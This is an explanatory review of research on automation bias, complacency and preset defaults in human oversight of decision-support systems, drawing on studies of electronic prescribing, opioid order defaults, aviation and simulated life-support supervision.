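# Automation bias and default settings in human monitoring of decision-support systems

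## Automation bias, complacency and defaults: the terms and where they came from

Automation bias is using a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The term applies to people who work with a decision-support system, or aid, which gives alarms, recommendations or preset values while a person remains responsible for the decision. That person, the operator, may be a pilot, a physician, a ship's officer or a software developer. The aid is usually right, and the operator's job is to catch its errors.

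*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) discusses a prescribing error that hospital and pharmacy staff did not catch. Doctors planned to send a 33-year-old man with epilepsy home on 500 mg of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, once a day. The hospital's prescribing software filled in "three times daily" by default for every phenytoin order. The resident who wrote the prescription was busy and new to the software, and did not notice the wrong frequency, although the resident's own discharge note gave the correct one. The resident then overrode an alert about the unusually high dose. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode a similar warning, and the community pharmacy raised no question. The patient took three times the intended amount for two days, until his mother saw that he had difficulty walking. The harm was temporary, and the hospital changed the default frequency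 to once daily.

### Omission errors, commission errors and complacency

An omission error occurs when the operator fails to notice or act on a problem because the aid does not flag it. A commission error occurs when the operator follows the aid's wrong output even though contrary evidence is available.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated prescribing screen and gave 120 medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, nine patient histories with lists of medicines to prescribe. Every list contained one medicine that the patient should not have received, and the students could open a standard drug reference at any point. In a third of the scenarios, the decision aid failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised an alert against a safe one. Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine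 and a commission error if they dropped the safe one because of the alert.

By this test the phenytoin order was a commission error, though an unusual one. The preset frequency was wrong and the resident's own note contained evidence against it, but the resident followed the software just by leaving the preset unchanged. Unlike a false alert, a wrong default can do harm without anyone acting on it.

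Complacency means checking an automated function less often than its possible failures call for, so an operator can be complacent for years without making an error, as long as the aid makes none. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which had developed separately, and proposed a single attention-based model to explain both. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on identical events with and without an aid and traced at least the omission errors to the aid's presence, which is some evidence that automation bias is not just carelessness.

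### Three kinds of default

A default is whatever takes effect unless the operator changes it. The word covers three arrangements that differ in what happens when the operator does nothing.

A *preset value* is one that the software has already entered in a field, such as a dose, a frequency or a time. If the physician signs the order without changing it, the order goes out with that value. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state body that collects reports of medical errors, described a patient who was temporarily harmed because somebody accepted a default dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than intended. Another patient received an extra dose of morphine because the default administration time was too soon after the previous dose.

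A *preselected recommendation* is a whole course of action that the aid has drafted or ticked in advance. If the physician changes nothing before signing, the patient gets the recommended treatment. Some hospital systems propose a complete order as soon as the physician picks a medicine. Staff interviewed for *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* said that physicians sometimes accepted such orders inadvertently and that pharmacists had to correct them. The staff found the problem worst on admissions wards, where the physician should be recording the medicines a patient already takes but the system proposes a typical order.

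A *preset operating mode* governs what the system does by itself as time passes, and it takes effect without anyone signing off. Automated stop times are the standard hospital example. The software ends a drug order after a set period unless a clinician renews it. One of the Pennsylvania reports concerned a patient whose temperature spiked after a default stop time had cancelled an antibiotic.

Users distinguish less clearly than designers do between a preset value and a recommendation, so they may treat a number entered for convenience as advice. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports that many participants were influenced by the preset number of doses, partly because it signalled what was expected and appropriate. One resident said of the hospital's record software, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic."

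The Pennsylvania analysts found 324 reports of errors involving defaults, of which 314 had harmed nobody and four had caused temporary harm. Of the total, 200 were wrong-time errors and 71 were wrong-dose errors. Such reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they depend on somebody noticing the error and filing it, and they don't include a count of the orders that went well. Baysari and her co-workers measured a rate in two commercial prescribing systems. Physicians failed to correct a wrong default time 17 times per 100 admissions in one system and 3 times per 100 in the other. A gap that wide suggests that screen design matters a good deal, though the hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

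### From the control room to the cockpit

Concern about human monitors predates the term automation bias. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) dealt mainly with process plants, where engineers had automated normal operation and kept a person on hand for abnormal conditions. She argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including monitoring the automation.

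People monitor automated systems poorly, however diligent they are. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not closely monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

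Her other objection, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," applies even to an operator who never tires. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

The phenytoin order illustrates only the attention problem, since anyone who compared the screen with the discharge note would have caught the mistake in seconds. An aid that reads X-rays may present both problems, because a physician who does look at the X-ray may still be unable to tell that the aid is wrong.

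The term "automation bias" came from aviation research in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used it in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. They were working at NASA's Ames Research Center, at a time when computers flew the aircraft, diagnosed malfunctions and recommended or carried out decisions. In later work, which included simulator experiments with airline pilots, Mosier and her co-authors defined the bias by the two errors described above. In their account, both errors occur when an operator relies on an automated cue instead of searching vigilantly.

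In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. The phenytoin prescription involved both misuse and disuse, because the resident relied too much on the preset frequency and too little on the alert.

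### Hits, misses, false alarms and thresholds

Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which they blamed on designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. An aid that watches for a problem can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The table below names each outcome and shows how often the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment made errors after it.

| The aid's output | The medicine | Name of the outcome | The student's error, and how often it occurred |
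|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Dangerous | Hit | Prescribed it despite the alert: 8% |
| No alert | Dangerous | Miss | Prescribed it (omission error): 78% |
| Alert | Safe | False alarm | Left it out (commission error): 64% |
| No alert | Safe | Correct silence | Left it out anyway: 5% |

Students who worked with no aid prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios and left out the safe one in 7%. A working aid therefore helped a great deal, but students did worse when the aid failed to alert them to a danger than when they had no aid. This was despite the experimenters' warning that alerts were occasionally wrong and their instruction to double-check with the drug reference. One weakness of the design is that every faulty scenario combined a miss with a false alarm, so a student who had just dealt with one alert may have assumed that the list had no other problems. The 78% may therefore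 overstate the effect of a missing alert by itself.

The *decision threshold* is the amount of evidence an aid or a person requires before declaring a problem. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also produces more false alarms. Raising it does the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error at once requires better evidence.

The *base rate* is how common a problem is, and it affects how likely an alert is to be correct. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. An aid flags 9 of those 10, but it also flags one in ten of the 990 safe ones, so 99 of its 108 alerts are false. A physician who overrides eleven of every twelve alerts is acting sensibly if the overridden alerts are the false ones.

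Real override rates are similar. Baysari cites studies in which physicians overrode up to 95% of alerts, and says the overrides were often entirely appropriate because many alerts were technically valid but clinically irrelevant. The resident in the phenytoin case had probably seen many such alerts.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Researchers cannot tell from an error count what the operator was thinking. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, the operator follows the aid's advice, or does nothing when it gives no alert, without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence. In *strong* automation bias, the operator has attended to the contrary evidence but still defers to the aid. Weak bias fits the cockpit researchers' idea of a mental shortcut and overlaps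 heavily with complacency, while strong bias suggests excessive trust in the machine.

Both require contrary evidence that someone with the operator's expertise could have recognised without unreasonable effort. A physician who accepts a wrong dose without the means or time to check it has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

Showing the discharge note beside the order might well prevent the weak form, but it would not help a resident who reads both and believes the software.

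For evidence on whether the strong form exists, Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach and others. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

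A sceptic can answer that an expert who feels unsure and knows the aid is good acts rationally by deferring, even if some of those decisions turn out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's real performance warrants, however confident or unsure the operator feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was built on data with too few gig workers, but accepts its score for a gig worker anyway. The example is persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt that score. The experiment recorded no such reason for the pathologists, and a split of 29 to 38 is close enough to even that their deference looks more like a poor bet than a bias.

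In another experiment they cite, by Klingbeil and others, players in a trust game first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The stakes were those of a laboratory game, but this result is harder to explain away because the players had already formed their own view and the label alone made the difference.

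In an intermediate case, known as "looking but not seeing", people make commission errors even after opening all the information they need. Lyell and colleagues point to studies that found this effect. A record of what an operator had on the screen is therefore not enough to determine which form of the bias occurred.

### Automation bias with current AI tools

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 independent experts helped guide, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and reports that the evidence for tasks done with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025.

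Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. One would expect the effect of effort from weak bias, and from any default that is easier to leave than to change. The effect of attitude looks more like excessive trust. In another study they cite, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted toward the opinions it suggested, both in the text and in their own views. The "wrong output" in that study was an opinion, so nobody could have identified it as an error by looking it up.

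Bengio and colleagues caution that the strength and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. They add that independent researchers have little access to data on how people use chatbots, which makes it hard to say how often users accept wrong output in ordinary work.

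## Why people leave a preset option in place

The most obvious reason people leave a preset option in place is that changing it takes effort, as in the annotation experiment above. But they may also read the default as advice, treat it as a starting point from which any change feels like a loss, or expect blame if they change it and turn out to be wrong. Designers need to know which reason applies, because a quicker menu won't influence a physician who thinks the preset dose is hospital policy.

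### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. In each, some people faced an opt-out version of a choice, where they got the option unless they declined it, and others an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no outcomes, the average gap was 27 percentage points. That gap is between two opposite defaults, so a single default would presumably move fewer people relative to a screen with no default.

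Of the 58 effects, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant but negative. Sampling error accounted for only 2% of the variation, so most of it reflects real differences between the studies. One statistical check for publication bias suggested that larger effects were missing, rather than the null results that are the usual concern. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 0.80, but the variation between studies makes such checks unreliable.

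Many of these choices concerned purchases, the environment or personal health, and often there was no wrong answer to catch. Hospital studies are closer to the operator's situation. Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed 18 studies of changes to hospital software other than alerts that interrupt the user. Nine of the changes involved defaults, and all nine moved care in the direction the hospital wanted.

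The most convincing of these studies, by Olson, concerned a blood test that physicians can order after a platelet transfusion to count the patient's platelets. While the test was an optional box on the order form, physicians ordered it after 7% of transfusions. The figure rose to 59.4% when the hospital ticked the box in advance, and fell back to 7.5% when it removed the tick. This reversal makes it unlikely that a training campaign or a change in the patients caused the rise. It also shows that the physicians had not come to believe in the test, since almost all of the extra ordering stopped when the tick was removed.

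A reminder can be much weaker than a default. One hospital in the review put a reminder about influenza vaccination on the nurses' task list and saw no significant change. When it combined the reminder with a preselected vaccination order, 36% of patients got the vaccine, against fewer than 5% of the comparison group the year before.

None of the default studies had a low risk of bias, however, and "improvement" meant only that orders had moved in the intended direction. In one study in the review, the change was reversed because test ordering had risen to a level that was probably inappropriate. In another, a new default of 10 or 20 opioid tablets raised the share of 10-tablet prescriptions from 20.6% to 43.3% but left the average number of tablets unchanged, possibly because the default increased some smaller prescriptions as well as reducing some larger ones.

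### The effort of changing it

People may keep using a preset option because it is convenient. For example, physicians in a Bristol intensive care unit meant to use less starch, an intravenous fluid, but went on giving it regularly while their prescribing software included it in a template of fluids. In April 2009 the unit removed starch from the template, though physicians could still prescribe it from elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013) reported in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* that the average volume per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml.

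The template was really a short menu, although the unit called starch a default option. If the physician did nothing, the patient got no starch. The result therefore shows the influence of having an option close at hand, which is related to a default but not the same. The design was also weak because it had no comparison unit, and the data covered only five months before the change but more than three years after it. Any other reason for giving up starch in those years would have added to the apparent effect.

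Requiring extra work does not always have a lasting effect. Raban and colleagues describe a hospital that abolished recurring orders for daily laboratory tests, so physicians had to order each day's tests by hand. Ordering fell by 8.5% but returned to its old level within a year. By contrast, the three studies of defaults that collected data for a year or more all reported lasting effects.

Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*, studied two New York organisations, an academic practice and a network of community health centres. Both set the default for new short-acting opioid prescriptions to 12 pills, a three-day supply in line with national guidance. The researchers counted 9 keystrokes to accept the default and 24 to write a prescription outside the guidance. Prescriptions had been getting smaller for years, so they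 estimated the existing trend and checked whether prescribing departed from it when the default changed.

At the academic practice, the share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from an average of 12% to 31%, with an immediate jump of 11 percentage points after allowing for the trend. At the health centres, where 44% of prescriptions already complied, the estimated jump was 7 points and not statistically significant. Ancker and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, meaning that most prescribers willing to comply already did, but 44% is rather low for a ceiling. The health centres also wrote only about a fifth as many prescriptions, and their confidence interval ran from about −2 to 17 points, which includes the 11 points found at the academic practice, so a similar effect could easily have gone undetected there.

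The keystroke totals are harder to reconcile with the effort explanation. Before the change, the order form at the health centres was blank and every prescription took 24 keystrokes. Afterwards, a compliant prescription took 15 fewer. Yet prescribers wrote 148 compliant prescriptions in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after. Opioid prescribing as a whole was falling, which may hide a small shift, but evidently few prescribers switched to compliant prescriptions to save keystrokes.

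Jachimowicz and colleagues found little sign in their 58 datasets that people keep defaults because changing them takes effort. Two trained coders rated how much easier each study's design made it to keep the default than to change it, and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because ease hardly varied from study to study. It varies a lot outside the laboratory. For example, Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

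If people keep defaults to save thought, they should decide faster when a default is present. Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues (2025), in *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices*, tested this by tracking people's eyes as they chose between two items, such as a healthy snack and an indulgent one. The default did not produce quick, unreflective decisions, and Sullivan says in LSE's *How app defaults nudge everyday choices* (2025) that people took more time and effort when one was present. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep defaults only to save effort, at least for choices this simple. Choosing either snack takes one click, however, so the experiments are weaker evidence about a prescriber who would have to reopen an order and fill in several fields.

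Time pressure strengthens defaults. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports four experiments in which the default had a larger advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. The pattern held whether people set their own pace or the experimenters limited their time, even when participants did not know about the limit. This is compatible with Sullivan's result. A default may give one option an initial advantage that people can overcome only if they have time to think further. The resident who missed the wrong phenytoin frequency was busy, and that may have mattered more than the few keystrokes needed to correct it.

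### Reading the default as advice

A user can reasonably suppose that whoever chose the preset value had a reason. Psychologists call this endorsement. In the meta-analysis, coders rated each default from 0 to 2 for how strongly it would come across as a recommendation, and each additional point was associated with an increase of 0.32 in d. That is large relative to the average effect of 0.68, although the two coders agreed only moderately on the ratings. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

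In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) studied 237 patients aged 12 to 25 who had their tonsils out at the University of Michigan. The children's service lowered its default opioid prescription from 30 doses to 12. Its chief emailed staff that the order form was changing but did not say how, so the new number was not announced as advice. The adult service kept its old arrangements and was the comparison group.

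Prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose from 1.4% to 44.3% on the children's service and fell from 4.3% to none on the adult service. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the increase relative to the adult service was 45.5 percentage points. The number of doses prescribed fell by 29.2% relative to the adult service, and pain control did not change significantly. The result for refills is less reassuring, with an estimated increase of 22.6 percentage points and a confidence interval from just below zero to 45.5.

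None of the 16 surgeons interviewed afterwards for *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* had noticed the new default. Ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription under it, and several of them believed it had made no difference to them. When asked how defaults work, some surgeons mentioned being rushed between operations and the tendency to leave a number that is already there. One resident assumed that whoever built the order form had used data and thought it through. A senior surgeon said that defaults influenced the residents, who were busy, but not the surgeon's own prescribing.

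Those answers are the surgeons' theories about defaults in general, because people who did not notice a change cannot remember why they went along with it. The resident's trust was partly justified, since the researchers had chosen 12 after asking earlier patients how many doses they used, and the median was 6.5. But the old default of 30 was more than four times that median and had appeared in the same form with the same apparent authority, so users who assume a preset was chosen for good reasons will also trust a bad one.

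Many of the surgeons looked at the default number of doses and changed it, or wrote the prescription some other way. They prescribed an average of 22.3 doses under the old default of 30, and 16.1 under the new default of 12.

### The default as a reference point

A default can also influence people who don't take it as advice. If they regard the preset option as something they already have (endowment), they judge the alternatives by what they would gain and lose by switching, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size (loss aversion). In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, arbitrarily labeling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive.

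In the meta-analysis, defaults had effects 0.31 larger when coders judged that they were likely to seem like the status quo. That result fell just short of significance under a stricter method that accounted for several effects coming from the same study, so it is weaker evidence than the endorsement result.

Sullivan's eye-tracking data also suggest that defaults change how people value the options. The best-fitting model added a bonus, called a "golden halo", to the value of whichever option was the default. This bonus increased indulgent choices when the indulgent option was the default, but it had little effect when the default was practical or conflicted with the person's goal. For example, someone craving a treat mostly ignored a healthy default. This is mildly encouraging for operators, since a pilot or physician with a definite aim should be harder to sway than one who has no view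 yet.

Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012), in *The default pull*, designed a simple task that removed many of the usual reasons for keeping a default, and defaults still had a substantial effect. They think a default leads an unsure person to begin by asking "do I want this one?", and that asking this biases the person toward the default. A monitor who begins with "is this dose all right?" instead of "what dose does this patient need?" is in a similar position, though the experiments did not involve monitoring.

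### Blame, and the price of overruling

An operator may disagree with the aid and still follow it, because a mistake made against the aid's advice is worse for the operator than one made by following it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm recommends either a safe action or a risky one, such as jailing a defendant or releasing him on bail. The judge and the algorithm each have some information the other lacks, and the judge sees the recommendation before deciding.

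McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker who faces a personal penalty for going against a recommendation and proving to be wrong. This penalty makes the recommendation a default action. Their examples include a doctor who comes under scrutiny when a patient is harmed after the doctor departed from an algorithmic standard, and a manager who hired someone against the advice of a test. A decision-maker who cared only about the outcome would treat the recommendation as one more piece of evidence and, if they understood it, would on average decide at least as well with it as without it.

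To see how this changes a decision in a simplified case, suppose that both kinds of error carry a loss of *c*, and that overruling the aid always adds a loss of *k* for the operator, for instance because each override needs a written justification. After considering all the evidence, the operator puts the probability that the aid is wrong at *p*.

- Following the aid has an expected cost of *pc*.
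- Overruling it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* + *k*.

Overruling the aid has a lower expected loss only when *p*, the probability that the aid is wrong, exceeds 1/2 + *k*/(2*c*), where *c* is the loss from a wrong decision and *k* is the extra loss from overruling. If *k* is zero, the operator overrules whenever the aid is more likely wrong than right. If *k* = 0.4*c*, the operator overrules only when *p* exceeds 70%.

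Suppose that in 100 cases the operator correctly judges that the aid has a 60% chance of being wrong. Following it produces 60 errors and overruling it would produce 40. The operator follows it, because the burden of 100 overrides, at 0.4*c* each, would outweigh the 20 errors they prevent. The operator does not trust the aid too much, though the behaviour would look like strong automation bias to an observer. Training people to be more sceptical would not help, because the operator already thinks the aid is probably wrong.

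In the illustration, the operator incurs an extra penalty for every override, which McLaughlin and Spiess treat as an extension of their model. In their main version, the operator incurs it only for mistaken overrides, and the same penalty of 0.4*c* raises the threshold to about 58%. The difference matters most when the operator is sure the aid is wrong. An operator penalized for every override will still follow the aid if *k* is larger than *c*, whereas one penalized only for mistakes will always overrule it.

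Loss aversion leads to the same formula as blame for mistakes. If the operator takes the recommended action as the reference point and counts losses double, the threshold for overriding it is two-thirds. A record of decisions therefore cannot show whether an operator feared being blamed in an audit or disliked giving up the recommended action.

People are usually blamed more for wrongly ignoring cautious advice than for wrongly following it. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to explain it to an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant will probably never learn of the mistake. So the model mainly predicts that people will follow cautious advice too often. This can be consistent with the high override rates for prescribing alerts. In the earlier invented example, 92% of alerts were false, which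 is above even the 70% threshold.

When the personal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation are serious enough, the recommendation can be worse than none, particularly if the operator knows more than the aid. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that an aid should give the recommendation that operators follow too often less frequently than its own estimate would suggest. They also conclude that it should answer "don't know" when its estimate falls in the middle range, where its advice adds little information but still penalizes disagreement.

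This is all theory, and nobody has measured *k* for a working physician or judge. A comment in the Michigan interviews suggests that it may exist. One resident said that if an adult tonsillectomy patient went home without an opioid prescription, the supervising surgeon would think the resident had forgotten it.

### When experience turns people against a default

The two studies in the meta-analysis in which making an option the default reduced its uptake both concerned medical prevention. Fewer patients turned up for repeat colonoscopies when a clinic booked them by default, and fewer parents consented to a hypothetical school vaccination of teenage boys when researchers described it as the default. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, noticed that each default protected people against something unlikely, and they designed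 an experiment based on this observation.

In the first study, 180 people recruited online made 100 choices between two keys, one of which was labelled "recommended default for most users". The labelled key switched sides at random, and after each choice participants saw how many points each key had given. Points raised their chance of a $1.50 bonus. For one group, the default always gave 0.1 points more than the other key. For the other group, it gave 1 point less in 90% of trials and 10 points more in the remaining 10%. The default was again better by 0.1 points on average, because it protected people from rare large losses.

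People accepted the default in 88% of trials when it always paid more, but in only 36% when it was protective. Without the label, participants could not have known which side held the better key and would have picked it half the time, so the label made the protective group do worse than chance. Most people trusted the label at first, and 73% across the two groups accepted the default on the first trial. In the protective group, acceptance then dropped to about 25% within 20 trials and recovered to around 40%.

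In the second study, with 165 people, the computer preselected the recommended option as the default, and participants only had to press "Next" to accept it. The button did not work for the first two seconds, so that no one would accept the default just to save time. About 90% kept the default at first. Over all 100 trials, people kept it 89% of the time when it always paid more and 33% of the time when it was protective. In the protective case, people tended to drop the default after a few trials in which it was slightly worse.

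Roth and colleagues explain this by supposing that people recall a few past cases and choose what would have worked best in them. If they recall five trials at random, the chance that at least one includes the rare loss is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. In the other 59% of samples, the default looks like a bad deal. Someone who chose this way would accept the protective default in about 41% of trials, not far above the 36% and 33% that the researchers observed.

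In the first study, people who reacted more strongly to the last outcome were no more likely to end up rejecting the default, so the data do not support the explanation that a few participants chasing the latest result produced the averages. The reversal may depend on the design, because the label let participants find the riskier key, which they could not otherwise have identified. The researchers did not test keys in fixed positions, but their model predicts that the default would then have helped slightly, with 46% choosing the safe key by the last trial instead of 40%.

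Like most research on defaults, these experiments measured choices rather than vigilance, and their participants had nothing to verify. The hospital figures have the same limit, because a physician who left the platelet-count box ticked may have considered the test or never seen the box. Applying the results to an operator who is supposed to catch errors is therefore an inference.

Unlike Roth's participants, who risked a rare loss by rejecting a good default, that operator risks one by accepting a faulty default unchecked. Accepting also brings the small, frequent reward, because skipping the check saves a little time in nearly every case. If the default is wrong once in a hundred cases, the chance that five remembered cases include a failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. About 95% of the time, then, an operator who judged by such samples would see no reason to check. A sample would need 69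 cases to have an even chance of including a failure. These figures may be too optimistic, because Roth's participants learned after every trial what the other choice would have paid, while an operator who accepts a wrong preset may never learn of the error.

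## How a displayed recommendation changes where operators look

An operator can miss an aid's error even after checking the underlying data. To catch the error, the operator has to open the data, look at enough of it, understand what it means for the case, and be willing to act on it. A displayed recommendation can interfere with any of these steps, and a remedy that works for one may not help with the others.

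### One decision, step by step

Lyell and colleagues' prescribing simulator logged which drug references each student opened and for how long. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) uses those logs to examine how the students checked their prescriptions. The analysis covers six patient cases for each of the 120 students, three with a short list of medicines and three with a long one. In each group of three, one case came with a correct aid, one with a faulty aid and one with no aid.

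An alert seems to draw students' checking toward the medicine it names. Students looked up the dangerous medicine about as often when the aid flagged it as when they had no aid, but significantly fewer looked it up when the aid flagged a safe medicine instead.

Eleven students opened no references in any of their six cases, and 34 opened at least one in every case. In the cases where students opened references, they spent 34% of their working time reading them when they had no aid, 26.6% when they had a faulty aid and 18.2% when they had a correct one.

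Operators who open a reference still have to read enough of it. Students who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. The share also fell from 33.6% in cases with three medicines to 19.5% in cases with eight. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for the shorter cases and 5 minutes 25 seconds for the longer ones, so students seem to have spent about a minute on references in both, even though the longer cases had five more medicines to check.

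The student then has to interpret the information by connecting a warning in the reference with something in the patient's history, such as an allergy or a test result. A student can read both without making the connection. Finally, the student has to act. Removing a medicine that the aid had flagged was enough to resolve the alert, but keeping it meant overriding the alert and giving a reason, which is a small version of the penalty for overruling in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

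The experimenters decided which cases came with an aid, so the aid probably caused the drop in reading time. The evidence that reading less caused more errors is weaker. The paper calls this link very likely causal, but students who know more pharmacology may both check more carefully and make fewer mistakes.

### How uneventful experience reduces checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to how operators allocate attention. Their model begins with a person's readiness to leave an aid unchecked. This depends on the aid, including how reliable it has been, and on the person, including how much they trust machines.

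An operator's readiness to rely on the aid matters more when the operator has other work to do. An operator with nothing else to do may check the aid anyway. One who also has manual tasks will tend to put them first, because they soon go wrong if neglected, while the aid usually doesn't. The operator then looks at the underlying data less often or without much thought.

If an operator skips a check and the aid was right, the operator has saved time without ill effect and becomes a little more willing to skip the next check. If the aid was wrong and the operator finds out, the operator becomes more careful. Good aids rarely fail, so most of this feedback makes the operator check less.

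Suppose a ship's officer has paperwork to finish during the watch and a collision alarm that has worked for months. Each time the officer relies on the alarm instead of looking out of the window, the paperwork gets done and no ship appears. After enough such watches, the officer may hardly look out at all, without deciding to stop.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from their review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Later work on training with deliberate failures partly tests the claim about training. They fairly call their model a heuristic framework, since it lists many influences without estimating their size. It would be hard to find a result that refuted the whole model, but its emphasis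 on competing tasks distinguishes it from the older explanation that people are bad at watching for long periods.

### Busy operators and tired ones

The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited concern a person who keeps watching one source and notices less as time passes. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, so the operator may be alert but busy with something else. Shorter watches should help a person whose vigilance is fading, but they would do little for an officer occupied with paperwork, because the habit of attending to other tasks carries over from one watch to the next.

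In experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch at the Berlin Institute of Technology, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the researchers knew which data each person had opened. Participants also had to write down carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

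In one of these experiments, 32 engineering students worked one session by day and another at night after more than 20 hours awake. When sleepy, they opened 97% of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92% by day, and spent longer checking them. This suggests that complacency is not mainly a result of fading alertness. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

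The sleepy students responded to the icon more slowly as the night went on, which suggests that they protected the main task by giving less attention to a minor one. The two groups had only 16 students each, and students in a sleep experiment may be unusually careful because they know they are tired. Still, the result fits a change in how people allocate attention better than a drop in how much they have left.

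### Opening the data and still following the aid

In that experiment, most of the errors look like failures to check. The seven daytime students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. The seven had also checked less and less over the session.

Other participants in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's research opened the contradicting data and followed the aid anyway. The researchers concluded that incomplete checking explains only some commission errors. In other cases, the operator notices the contradiction but discounts it, or looks at the reading without taking it in, the "looking but not seeing" that Lyell and colleagues mentioned.

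Researchers could ask operators afterwards what a reading was, to learn whether they discounted it or looked at it without taking it in. Operators who discounted a low oxygen flow, perhaps assuming that the sensor was broken, should be able to report the reading, unlike those who never took it in.

In the prescribing logs, students often appeared to look at information without taking it in. When the aid was faulty, 46% of students made an omission error even though they had opened the reference that would have revealed the danger. Among those who opened the reference contradicting a false alert, 45.9% still dropped the safe medicine.

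The aid explains at most part of these misses, because 35% of students without an aid also missed the dangerous medicine after opening its reference. They had no recommendation to defer to, so they must have read carelessly, stopped too soon or misunderstood what they read. The gap between 35% and the 46% who missed it with an aid is a better measure of the aid's effect than the 46% alone, but it is uncertain because students who opened the reference with an aid may have differed from those who opened it without one.

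### Competing tasks or difficult checks

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested whether automation bias depends on competing tasks, which would mean that an operator with only one job should be fairly safe from it. They reviewed studies published between 1983 and 2015, including only experiments in which participants could have done the task by hand and could check whether the aid was right. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, six of them from health care.

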